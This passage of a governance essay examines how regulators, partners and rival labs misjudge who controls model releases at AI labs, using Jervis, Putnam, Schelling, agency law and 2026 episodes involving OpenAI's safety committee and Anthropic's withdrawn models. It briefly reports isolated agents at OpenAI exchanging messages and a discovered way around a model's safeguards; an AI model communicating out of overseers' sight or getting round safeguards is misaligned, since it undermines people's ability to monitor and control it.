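Outsiders also see a biased sample of precedents. Altman's dismissal was public, but the SSC's two requests for delay stayed secret until a lawsuit revealed them. A chief executive who drops a launch because a colleague objects may leave no public trace. Precedents also go out of date. Of the six directors on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman, only he and Adam D'Angelo were directors in September 2026.

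### Jervis on rivals that look too well organised

Research on international relations suggests that outsiders' most likely mistake is to overestimate how centralized an organization is. In his 1968 article *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed that governments tend to see others' behaviour as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". They see the finished policy but not the internal process behind it, and they construct a rational explanation for it, although they know that their own policies do not come about that way.

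Jervis developed the idea in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976; new edition 2017). Yuqi's *preception and misperception in IP* (2021), a reader's notes on the book, records two special cases. Countries outside an alliance overestimate its unity more than its members do, and hostile blocs overestimate each other's unity. If this holds for companies, a lab's rivals should overestimate its unity more often than its partners do.

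A related hypothesis in the 1968 article is that a government tends to take the position of another country's foreign office for that of the whole government, because it gets most of its information about that country's policies from the foreign office. In 1918 the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was ready to act in Siberia without American consent. Their ambassadors had mostly talked to the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to the minority that favoured doing so.

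Government officials mostly meet a lab's policy staff, while cloud companies mostly deal with its partnership managers. Each group could therefore mistake the department it deals with for the whole company.

Jervis calls his claims hypotheses and supports them mainly with historical examples, not measurements. He also cites some evidence from outside diplomacy. A 1964 book on industrial conflict noted that each side in a labour dispute may wrongly believe that the other is taking orders from higher up, either from the union's international office or from company headquarters. Another observation he cites is that Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tend to see the other party as more disciplined, though they can't both be right.

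The hypothesis is harder to apply to a company with a dominant founder or chief executive, because outsiders have less room to overestimate the authority of someone who settles most things. Suppose outsiders assume that the chief executive of any lab settles nine safety disputes in ten. If the true figure is eight at a lab whose founder controls the votes and four at a lab with a strong board committee, their estimate is too high by one dispute in ten at the first lab and by five in ten at the second. On this reasoning, outsiders should misjudge OpenAI more than Meta or xAI.

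Not everything a company does is deliberate, even when it has a dominant founder. The OpenAI team that noticed isolated agents exchanging messages in May 2026 did not understand what this meant. Anyone who thinks of OpenAI as a single person will conclude that it knew about the danger in May and carried on. The same misunderstanding could arise at Meta, however many votes Mark Zuckerberg controls.

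Rival labs know more about each other than the diplomats Jervis describes knew about foreign governments, because researchers move between labs. Anthropic's founders all came from OpenAI, but they left in 2020, before the SSC existed, so their picture of the company may be detailed but out of date.

Jervis also argued that people overlook how well the evidence for their own theory would fit a different one. When German ships sailed towards Norway in 1940, British and Norwegian officials expected them to try to break out into the Atlantic and took their course as confirmation, although it also fitted an invasion. A chief executive announcing a launch on stage is similarly ambiguous evidence, because he would do so whether he had overruled everyone or had waited a month for a committee. A launch that he wanted and publicly promised but failed to get would be more informative.

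Nobody seems to have tested the centralisation hypothesis on AI companies, although a test would be fairly simple. A researcher could ask fifty officials who can stop a launch at each lab and compare their answers with the published rules. Without such a survey, we have good reason from Jervis to suspect that outsiders see labs as more centralised than they are, but we don't know how common this mistake is.

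### Whom regulators write to

California's 2025 memorandum is the clearest sign of how a regulator sees OpenAI. O'Brien noticed that the long document names only two people, Kolter and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The state's lawyers evidently thought Kolter's position important enough to write into the agreement, but they may not have seen him as the main authority over releases. Unlike the chief executive's job, his arrangement was unusual and needed to be spelled out, with a seat on one board and observer rights at the other.

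Other official inquiries have focused on Altman. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reported that allegations from the trial had prompted a House Oversight Committee probe, and that Republican attorneys general wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission to review his investments. As reported, these inquiries do not concern who approves models.

A legal demand also has to go to a party the law can bind. Commerce sent its June letter to Anthropic, and Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Neither choice shows which person the officials believed was in charge.

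The questions in such a letter are better evidence of what an official knows about who is in charge than the name of the addressee. An official who asks who approved a particular model presumably does not know. Bonta complained in November that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, so his office may well have sued without knowing who had decided to resume the tests. This is an inference from his complaint. Evidence on regulators is limited in general because most of their letters and information requests to labs are not public, and those that are mostly come from disputes.

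Officials may also overestimate their own influence. Jervis suggested that when others do what we want, we take too much credit. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. The officials who asked would naturally conclude that they had caused this, but OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful.

### What partners' contracts and actions suggest

Commercial contracts offer limited evidence of perceived authority. Each side commonly promises that the person signing has the authority to do so, which leaves the other side with little need to find out how its counterpart makes decisions.

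Under its published terms, Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, can take a disagreement with OpenAI about access or redactions to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Transluce has therefore agreed in writing to treat the committee as the place to appeal against management. The terms show how the parties expect to handle a dispute over an assessment, but only suggest who they believe is in charge of releases.

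We have to infer Microsoft's view mostly from its behaviour. It publicly described the joint Deployment Safety Board as reviewing models before their first release, yet the people who tested GPT-4 in India without that board's clearance apparently did not think they needed it. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board still had every formal power over the company, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Greg Brockman and their staff. Microsoft may have believed that they held the real control, or it may have had no view on that and only wanted to protect its investment in case they left. The actions are at odds with the public statement, and they probably deserve more weight because mistakes in them would have had serious consequences.

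### Rules that respond to a rival's models

Some labs' safety rules depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. In Anthropic's 2026 policy, one of the promises to delay a model that could automate AI research applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

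Both rules treat the competitor as a single actor. This does little harm in OpenAI's case, since a dangerous model is equally dangerous whoever approved it. But it could mislead a lab about its rival's intentions. A competitor who noticed GPT-4 answering Bing users in India would probably have assumed that OpenAI had chosen to launch it there, when Microsoft was running the test without clearance from the joint safety board.

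Anthropic's condition requires a forecast, so how a rival makes decisions internally matters more. Suppose a rival's executives are 90% likely to want to finish such a model this year, and its safety committee is 70% likely to let them, so the chance that they finish it is 63%. A lab that thinks the executives decide alone will put the chance at 90%, conclude that its own lead is about to disappear and see less reason to wait. Overestimating how centralised a rival is could therefore make a lab less cautious.

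OpenAI's Charter, its statement of founding principles, promises that if another developer that shares its values and takes safety seriously is about to reach artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing and help that developer. The restructuring agreements require the company to keep the Charter, but Not For Private Gain finds little public indication of how OpenAI now regards this commitment. To honour it, OpenAI would have to judge whether a rival took safety seriously, and it could hardly do that without a view on who controlled the rival and whether they would still control it a year later.

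The best public record of what one lab's leader thinks of another is *Musk v. Altman*. Altman testified that in 2017 Elon Musk pushed for complete control of a proposed for-profit subsidiary of OpenAI and would not sign a contract limiting that power, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Musk Wanted Control of OpenAI* (2026). California Insider reports that Altman also said Musk, who left the board in 2018, had not wanted to be associated with something he could not control. Musk's lawyer accused Altman of releasing a model without a safety review.

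Each side presented the other's leader as the person who decides everything, much as Jervis would expect. However, they were opponents in a lawsuit, and juries find it easier to blame a person than a procedure. Altman was giving his opinion of how Musk behaved nine years ago, so we can only infer what he believes about decisions at xAI today. There seems to be no comparable testimony about Google DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic.

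### Kolter and Taylor on the same day

By the time of the trial, press reports had given the public a strong impression of the SSC's authority. O'Brien wrote in November 2025 that the committee had the authority to halt releases it found unsafe, under a headline suggesting that Kolter might have one of the most important roles in the technology industry. A reader would conclude that the committee has the final say. In the same article, however, Kolter described its power more mildly, saying it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

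On 12 May 2026, the court heard Kolter and Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of the nonprofit and the company. Kolter described two formal requests for delay. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He said the public benefit corporation (PBC) is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization". Anyone who heard only this answer would think the nonprofit gives away money and has no part in releases.

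OpenAI's own announcement of the restructuring gives yet another impression. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* states that the Foundation controls the for-profit business.

These accounts can all be true. The company's staff run the tests and build the safeguards, and the SSC can stop a release if it is not satisfied. Similarly, an airline keeps its aircraft safe, but an aviation authority can ground them. On this reading, Taylor described who does the work, and the press exaggerated only slightly, because the committee can refuse a launch but not order one.

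Not For Private Gain takes Taylor's answer more seriously, as a sign that OpenAI's leaders see the nonprofit differently from how the restructuring agreements define it. This reading has some merit, because Taylor knows the structure as well as anyone and a question about researchers did not require him to say who "ensures safety". But the question was not about the committee, and OpenAI was also defending itself against the claim that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, which gave him a reason to talk about grants.

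Kolter's testimony is better evidence of what the committee can do, because he described particular occasions while Taylor made a general remark. Taylor's answer is more useful as evidence of perceived authority inside OpenAI. He chaired both boards, but apparently did not think of the nonprofit's power to stop a release when he summed up the nonprofit. A follow-up question about whether the nonprofit could halt a launch would have cleared up most of the confusion.

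### A public register of decisions

Labs could reduce this guesswork by publishing better evidence. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that each lab publish a map of who can stop a release, who can override the stop and which body must hear about an override. Each lab would also keep a register of consequential decisions, recording who supplied the evidence, who challenged the proposal beforehand, who decided, whether the lab could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary naming the decision's owner and anyone who had overridden a warning.

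Outsiders also require any claim about authority to come with a named person, a date, a number that someone else can check, and a procedure for halting a release, which the lab has either used or tested under independent observation. A lab that has neither used nor tested its procedure this way should admit it. OpenAI's public record meets this standard only in part.

| What the standard requires | Leadership's approval of releases | The SSC's power to halt them |
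|---|---|---|
| A named person | None, only "OpenAI Leadership" | Kolter as chair, though the members presumably decide together |
| A date | April 2025 | October 2025, in the restructuring agreements |
| A number | None published | Two formal requests for delay |
| A stop used or tested | GPT-6.1 Astra held back, by an unknown decision-maker | Used as a request, with no known independent test |

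OpenAI has therefore disclosed more about the committee that can stop a release than about the people who approve one.

The proposal also works poorly for committees such as the SSC. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask at one point which "person or body" owned a decision, but their standard allows only a person to be the owner. If five directors vote three to two for a delay, naming the chair as the owner would be misleading, particularly if he voted against it, so a register would have to list the votes.

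The most useful number in the register would be how many decisions changed after a challenge. Suppose two labs each consider 40 releases in a year and neither stops one. Staff at each lab challenge 12 of the proposals, and nine change as a result at the first lab but none at the second. A count of vetoes would make the labs look identical, while the register would show that objections affected decisions only at the first. Labs could game this number too. A product team that expected a challenge might propose a launch date two weeks too early so that it had something to concede.

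One objection is that named owners would become scapegoats. A company could name a middle manager and let her take the blame for a launch the chief executive wanted. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the owner must be senior enough for the name to mean something, and that the company must not be able to replace her to erase the trail. If things went wrong, reviewers would judge her on whether she had disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not on whether the launch had turned out well. They concede that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. For a safety-relevant release, the easiest choice to defend may be a delay, which deprives users of benefits they never learn about.

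Publishing names could also expose people to threats, bribes or pressure from foreign intelligence services. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a map of authority shows where to apply pressure. They would share the evidence and the names of those who raised objections only with the supervisor. This protects a junior critic but not the decision's owner, whose name appears in the public summary. Altman and Dario Amodei are already well known, so they would face little extra danger, but the head of a testing team might face much more.

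A lab could instead publish her job title and give her name only to regulators. The proposed standard does not accept a title in place of a name, but this seems the better compromise. A letter addressed to her title will still reach her, and names go out of date quickly. For example, OpenAI's previous head of safety systems announced his departure only days before the attack on Hugging Face.

The objection that a register may be accurate and still change nothing is harder to answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that in this case "the name is decoration". They propose a supervisor with the power to stop a release, first under a contract and later under a law, but for now they ask labs only to publish. They also concede that the theories they draw on do not show that their measures will work, and disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review.

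Publication alone is therefore a weak way to hold people responsible. It would be more useful to an official who needs to know whom to ask, because a correct name helps even if nobody is ever punished. The greater danger is that the register could be wrong. If a chief executive privately told the named owner what to decide, the entry would not show it, and outsiders would become more confident in a false belief about who was in charge.

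Testing the veto would only partly help. A lab could rehearse a halt and show that a model goes offline within an hour of the committee's order, but that would not show whether the committee would give the order against the wishes of a popular chief executive in the week of a rival's launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

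## What misjudged authority does to a negotiation

An outsider who is wrong about who controls a release may accept a promise the lab cannot keep, or turn down one it would have kept. Political scientists have studied the same problem between governments, whose negotiators usually need approval at home for what they agree to abroad.

### Bargaining at two tables

The standard account, Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), describes an international negotiation as a two-level game. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, the people each negotiator represents decide whether to ratify it. Putnam counts as ratification any process, formal or informal, that an agreement needs to take effect. If a government agrees to an austerity programme and the trade unions refuse to cooperate with it, ratification has failed.

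A side's win-set is the set of tentative agreements that its Level II would approve in a yes-or-no vote. Suppose a government agency wants Alder, the invented lab, to delay a model. The agency's superiors require at least 30 days, and Alder's board will accept up to 45, so both win-sets contain every delay from 30 to 45 days. If the board lowers its limit to 35, a deal is still possible and will probably suit Alder better. If it lowers the limit to 25, the win-sets no longer overlap and the talks fail. The board also cannot change the terms of a 40-day deal while approving it, because the agency would then have to agree to the new version.

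Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a party breaks its word because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which the negotiator meant to keep the promise but could not get it ratified. An example of the second is the Kennedy Round of trade talks, where American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. The threat of a penalty may prevent voluntary defection, but it does little to prevent involuntary defection if the negotiator doesn't control the vote.

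Negotiators often misjudge the other side's Level II. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to free its oil prices. Putnam reports that the negotiators usually misread politics in each other's countries. Most American officials did not realise that the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately wanted the stimulus and was using foreign pressure to overcome domestic opponents. A lab's chief executive might similarly welcome an official's demand for a delay that her product team would otherwise have blocked. The Bonn agreement succeeded anyway, so misjudging the other side doesn't always ruin a deal.

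### Who could refuse at a lab

Several bodies can undo what an AI lab's chief executive has promised. Which of them matter depends on whether the executive promised to release a model or hold it back.

| Possible ratifier | Could it defeat a promise to hold a model back? | Could it defeat a promise to release one? |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | Yes, by ordering a launch or replacing the chief executive | Yes, by ordering a delay |
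| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | No, it cannot order a launch | Yes, by requiring a halt |
| Owners, or a trust that elects directors | Only by changing the board, which is slow | Only by changing the board, probably too late |
| The state | Possibly, if competition law forbids rivals to make such a pact | Yes, as the Commerce Department showed in June 2026 |

If OpenAI promises a rival that it will pause, the rival therefore has little to fear from the SSC, which could even make the promise more reliable by requiring the pause itself. But a business partner who has a launch date from OpenAI's executives needs to know what the committee thinks. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can more or less approve his own promises, so the remaining risk is that he changes his mind.

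Employees can be informal ratifiers, like Putnam's trade unions, as OpenAI's board learned after it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

The negotiator also has a veto in practice. According to Putnam, perhaps 80% of the US Senate and public would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 with certain reservations that were acceptable to Britain and France, but President Wilson refused. An official who has won over a lab's directors may still fail to reach a deal if the lab's chief executive won't agree to one.

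Divisions inside a lab can make agreement easier. Suppose Alder has nine directors. Four would accept only a delay, four would accept only an outside audit, and one would accept either. Each proposal would pass by five votes to four. If eight directors would instead accept only a delay, an audit could not pass. Robert Jervis hypothesized that outsiders overestimate unity. An agency that made this mistake about the divided board might never ask for the audit.

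### What a wrong estimate costs

The following example uses invented numbers. Alder and a rival, Birch, have each finished a powerful model. Birch's chief executive sincerely promises to hold his model back if Alder does the same, but his board still has to ratify the promise. Before the board meets, Alder must decide whether to release its own model. Alder gains 6 if both labs hold back, loses 4 if only Alder holds back, and gains 2 if it releases, whatever Birch does.

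If p is the probability that Birch's board ratifies, holding back is worth 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4 to Alder. This is more than the 2 it gets from releasing only if p is above 0.6.

| Alder's estimate of p | True p | What Alder does | What it expects | What it gets on average | Best it could have done | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | Holds back | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | Releases | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

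Alder might make the mistake in the top row because it thinks Birch's chief executive decides everything. It might make the other mistake because it has heard that Birch's board is hostile, when in fact the board leaves such matters to him. With these payoffs, too little trust leads to a worse result than too much. Too little trust is also harder to discover, because Alder releases its model and never learns that Birch would have kept the promise. A lab that learns only from its visible mistakes may therefore become too suspicious.

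If Alder thinks 0.9 and 0.4 are equally likely, its average estimate is 0.65, so it holds back and expects 2.5. If it could find out which is true, it would hold back in one case and release in the other, for an average of 3.5. Information about how Birch makes decisions is therefore worth at most 1 to Alder. A source that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.5, and one right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because Alder would have no reason to act on its warnings.

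The calculation leaves out voluntary defection. If Birch's board is 90% likely to ratify and Birch is then 60% likely to keep its word, the chance of both is 54% and Alder should release. The calculation also counts only Alder's gains and losses. If a joint pause would spare the public a serious accident, the public loses more than Alder does when Alder wrongly refuses it.

A negotiator who doubts that a deal will be ratified also needs a better offer to accept it. If Alder puts p at 0.5, holding back is worth only 1, and Birch would have to add something worth more than 1 to persuade Alder. Putnam points out that a negotiator in Alder's position has a reason to pretend to doubt the other side's authority to get a better offer.

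The simplest remedy is for Alder to wait until Birch's board has voted. If that is impossible, the labs could hold back for a week at a time. Schelling (1956) recommends this approach in *An Essay on Bargaining* for cases where neither side trusts the other with a large promise. If Alder's loss of 4 built up evenly over ten weeks and Birch's board refused in the first week, Alder would lose about 0.4 before it could respond. The weekly approach works for public launches, which a rival can see, but not for use of the model inside Birch.

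Birch could also make its promise easier to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could promise not to exploit a decisive AI advantage over its adversaries. It distinguishes convincing them that the United States would not want to break the promise from making the promise unprofitable or impossible to break. Birch's chief executive can vouch for his own intentions but not for his directors', so he would do better to reduce what they could gain by breaking the promise, for instance by agreeing in advance that Birch will pay a large penalty if it launches.

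### When limited authority helps a negotiator

Schelling argues that a negotiator can also benefit from lacking authority. The central claim of his essay, later a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and the seller knows it. If the buyer is free to pay that much, the seller can hold out for it. But if the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

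This works only if the seller can see the limit, believes it, and cannot cheaply get it removed. In Schelling's example, a buyer has bet a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The limit therefore holds only if the third party is hard to reach or has a reason to refuse.

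Suppose Alder's chief executive tells the agency that her board will not allow a delay of more than 30 days. The agency cannot see the board's instructions, so at first it has only her word. She could show it a resolution, but she could also ask the directors to change that resolution by video the next morning. The agency can also write to the directors itself, and they may be more worried about a dispute with the government than she is. Her claim fails Schelling's conditions unless something outside her control, such as a charter or a contract, makes the limit hard to change. The same claim would be even less convincing from Zuckerberg, because he controls most of Meta's shareholder votes.

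OpenAI's chief executive can make this argument more convincingly, but only against pressure to launch sooner. If a partner demands an earlier date, he can reply that the SSC might refuse. That reply is credible because OpenAI's agreement with California makes the committee's power hard to remove.

Limited authority helps only against someone who needs an agreement. In June 2026, the Commerce Department did not need Anthropic's consent to restrict two of its models, so an uncooperative board would not have protected the company. The tactic can also cause a stalemate if both sides use it. If the law forbids the agency from accepting less than 60 days and Alder's board has irrevocably refused more than 30, both negotiators may regret the limits and be unable to remove them.

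A negotiator who stresses how little she controls also makes her promises less believable. Putnam's solution is to convince the other side that the proposed deal will certainly pass, but that one slightly better for them would probably fail. Before the Bonn summit, President Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Germany and then explained his political problems to Chancellor Schmidt in person. Carter persuaded him that he could not free oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981. Alder's chief executive could similarly bring a director to the meeting to confirm both the offer and its limit.

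The evidence for all this consists of examples. Schelling concedes that an observer can rarely tell whether a negotiator is using the tactic deliberately, which would make it hard to measure how often it works.

### Four mistakes about authority

| Mistake | Example | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a spokesman as able to bind the lab | An official accepts a promise of delay from Alder's head of policy | The official gives up other measures in exchange for a promise that the chief executive never approved |
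| Overlooking a veto-holder | A partner plans a product around a launch date from the chief executive | A board committee halts the launch after the partner has spent its money |
| Seeing bad faith where ratification failed | Birch's board rejects the pause and Alder calls its chief executive a liar | Alder retaliates and refuses later deals that would have held |
| Pressing someone who cannot concede | An official threatens the head of testing with an investigation unless Alder withdraws a model | Time passes, the threat achieves nothing, and the people who could withdraw the model may not hear of it |

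Before giving anything up, an official can ask who else must approve and when they will do so. This often keeps the official from relying on a spokesman or missing someone with a veto. The answer may be wrong, particularly if the company's negotiator has misunderstood its rules, but if it is in writing, the official can check it against the published framework.

Wrong beliefs about authority also make bad faith look more likely than it is. Suppose Alder thinks 20% of rivals would always break a promise like Birch's and the other 80% are honest. Honest rivals fail to get such a promise ratified 40% of the time. Out of 100 promises, 20 would fail through dishonesty and 32 through failed ratification. After a broken promise, the chance that the rival was dishonest is therefore about 38%. If Alder wrongly believes chief executives can always deliver, it will see no innocent explanation and put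 the chance at 100%.

Alder could also be too forgiving. Putnam warns that a negotiator who has changed her mind may blame the people at home. Alder could ask whether Birch's chief executive put the promise to his board and recommended it. If he did neither, Alder has good reason to treat the failure as his choice. But Birch may consider its board papers confidential, so a refusal to show them proves little.

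Pressing the wrong person can do harm as well as waste time. Schelling observes that a threat of mutual destruction cannot deter someone "too weak to enforce his will on those he represents", and the same is presumably true of lesser threats. Under enough pressure, the head of testing might promise to have the model withdrawn just to end the meeting, and the official would then be relying on a promise that the head of testing has no power to keep.

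A better approach is to find out who is blocking the concession and what would change their minds. When the International Monetary Fund negotiated with Italy in 1977, its representative talked directly to the trade unions and left-wing parties that opposed the terms, and revised the proposal to win them over. Putnam adds that Communist support for the revised agreement later collapsed because the party was divided. An official who reaches a lab's board committee may also find that its members disagree.

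### When a company must keep an unauthorised promise

Someone who relied on a promise from a person without the authority to make it can sometimes still hold the company to it. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an organisation is bound by the promises of a person it led others to reasonably believe could act for it. In *Goldston v Bandwidth Tech. Corp* (2008), a technology company's president had hired a law firm in exchange for 2% of the company's shares, without asking the board. The trial court held the agreement void, but the New York Appellate Division reversed that decision because hiring lawyers is a normal part of a president's job and the firm had no duty to check whether the board had agreed.

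Two years earlier, in *56 E. 87th Units Corp. v Kingsland Group, Inc* (2006), the same court, the New York Appellate Division, had ruled that a company was not liable for a loan its president had taken out in its name. He had diverted the money to his wife's business. The by-laws required the board to authorise the loan, and the lenders could not point to anything the company had said or done to suggest otherwise. They had relied on their dealings with the president's other businesses.

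Courts disagree about whether a president can bind a company to a large transaction. In a 1945 Virginia case, Justice Eggleston refused to hold a company to its president's contract to sell its main asset. In *Menard, Inc. v. Dage-MTI, Inc.* (2000), Justice Sullivan of the Indiana Supreme Court held a company to its president's sale of 30 acres for $1.45 million, although its board had refused to approve the deal. Another judge, writing separately, objected that lawyers would now struggle to advise clients who all understood that a sale needed the board's approval.

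A lab's chief executive can therefore probably bind it to an ordinary testing contract, and perhaps to a short delay for one customer, but probably not to going a year without its main product. Guidance from the New York State Bar Association (2020) requires people who deal with an agent to make reasonable efforts to learn the limits of the agent's authority. This is in some tension with the *Goldston* ruling, but the difference matters less for an unusual promise, which should prompt questions from anyone. If the lab has published a framework giving a committee a veto, a partner will struggle to argue that it reasonably thought the chief executive could ignore the committee.

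A company can also create authority by habit. A 2017 California ruling, excerpted by Alexi, recognises the authority of an officer who has used the same power before with the company's apparent consent. If Alder has honoured three delays that its head of policy promised, it may have to honour the fourth. Under section 2.05 of the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, a company can also be liable if it knows about someone's mistaken belief, takes no reasonable steps to correct it, and that person justifiably relies on that belief and suffers a loss. If Alder learns that the agency thinks its head of policy sets release dates, it should promptly write to the agency to correct this.

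Alder may sometimes want to be bound. Schelling describes a company's "right" to be sued as the power to make a promise, because others will do business with a company they can take to court. In the example of the two labs, suppose a court would make Birch pay Alder 5 for breaking its promise. If Alder held back alone, it would then gain 1 instead of losing 4, so it should hold back whenever p is above 0.2 instead of 0.6. This requires a contract that a court would enforce, and a court might not enforce a pact between competitors to delay products.

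A public pledge seldom creates an obligation of this kind, even when the chief executive makes it with the board's full support. Apparent authority determines whose words count as the company's, but it doesn't turn those words into a contract. A pledge usually isn't made to a particular party who gives something in return, and its wording often discourages people from relying on it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) calls the promises voluntary and says only that the companies "intend" to keep them in effect until regulation covers substantially the same issues.

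The law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argues that the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, can hold companies to their AI pledges. That would help the commission more than it would help a rival lab that had held back a model because it believed the pledge.

Companies have kept these promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour and found an average of 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that kept a promise without disclosing it would score badly. The scores also do not show whether a company chose to break its promise or its leaders failed to get the promise carried out.

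## Who spoke for the labs in three negotiations of 2026

AI labs made promises to outsiders in three negotiations in 2026. In June, Anthropic bargained with the US government to get two of its models back online. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI made matching pledges to let independent evaluators into their companies, and later that month six companies signed the White House Accord. Mistakes about who had authority explain less of what happened than one might expect. In June, Anthropic probably had more trouble working out who was making the decisions in Washington than officials had working out who was making them at Anthropic.

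### The Mythos list and Amazon's warning

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, followed several weeks of mistrust. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust — and then its flagship product*, a Washington Post report, describes a dispute over who could use Mythos. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations due to get early access, and the officials approved it. The company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. Officials complained that Anthropic took days to name them, and they suspected one, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut that company off. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the name.

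The two sides may have understood the approval differently. Anthropic could have regarded the list as a courtesy if it believed it needed no permission to add customers, while the officials who approved the 111 names could have believed they were setting a limit. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) already wanted export controls, but others in the administration thought them too drastic.

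Relations were also poor because the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over limits on the military use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, in April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both sides hoped to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the company's other dealings with the government.

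On 11 June, two days after Fable's launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Accounts differ on whether Amazon volunteered the warning or officials were already looking for evidence. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon had already told Anthropic, and that Jassy mentioned the problem to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he added that he was worried about every lab's most capable models. According to a Politico report relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

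Amazon had no known contractual right to stop an Anthropic release, yet Fable was offline by the evening after Jassy's call. Jassy may not have wanted that outcome, because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and an order against Anthropic's best models threatened that investment. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic, and President Trump later said that "a competitor and a part owner" had turned the company in. Jassy's motives matter less if several agencies had wanted export controls for weeks, because almost any credible warning might then have given them an opportunity to impose them.

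### Amodei's calls on 12 June

Officials wanted to speak to Amodei himself. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first contacted him around noon on Friday and that he joined a discussion about 75 minutes later. In the meantime, the company offered them other senior executives. Administration officials claimed they were told he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". He then took part in three calls with officials including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

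Amodei was the right person for the officials to approach. As chief executive, he is one of the two people who approve deployments under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy has no rule for withdrawing a model, but nobody in these accounts doubted that he could withdraw one. He refused because he thought the officials had misunderstood the problem. He distinguished the reported technique from a universal jailbreak, which would let a user get around the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks.

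The two sides disagree about whether officials gave him a real chance to cooperate. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to work with it. Someone familiar with the company's position denied this and said Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline to take the models down and no details of the threat. In its statement that evening, Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Each anonymous source had an obvious reason to blame the other side. Even the harsher account describes a disagreement over facts, which a better-informed choice of negotiator would not have settled.

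It was less clear who could make a concession for the government. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick called Amodei at Trump's direction to warn him that the letter was coming. After receiving it, Amodei called back because he realised that Anthropic would have to take the models offline altogether. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If Trump had already made the decision, Amodei was pressing someone who could not change it, though he may have known this and had nobody better to call.

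Bessent had led the administration's response to Mythos, and Lutnick had played little part until officials needed his department's power over exports. The White House was also changing its AI staff. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported on 18 June that David Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI policy, that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave, and that influence was shifting to a broader group. A company that had built a relationship with one official in April could easily find that it had to deal with a different one in June.

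### Tom Brown's part in the talks

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, talked to Lutnick and Cairncross several times over the weekend after the order. Several reports described him as Amodei's replacement. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic moves toward deal with U.S. to lift curbs on AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, said Brown had met senior officials while Amodei took a "hands-off role" that helped reduce friction. In September, Bloomberg wrote that Brown had led the negotiations.

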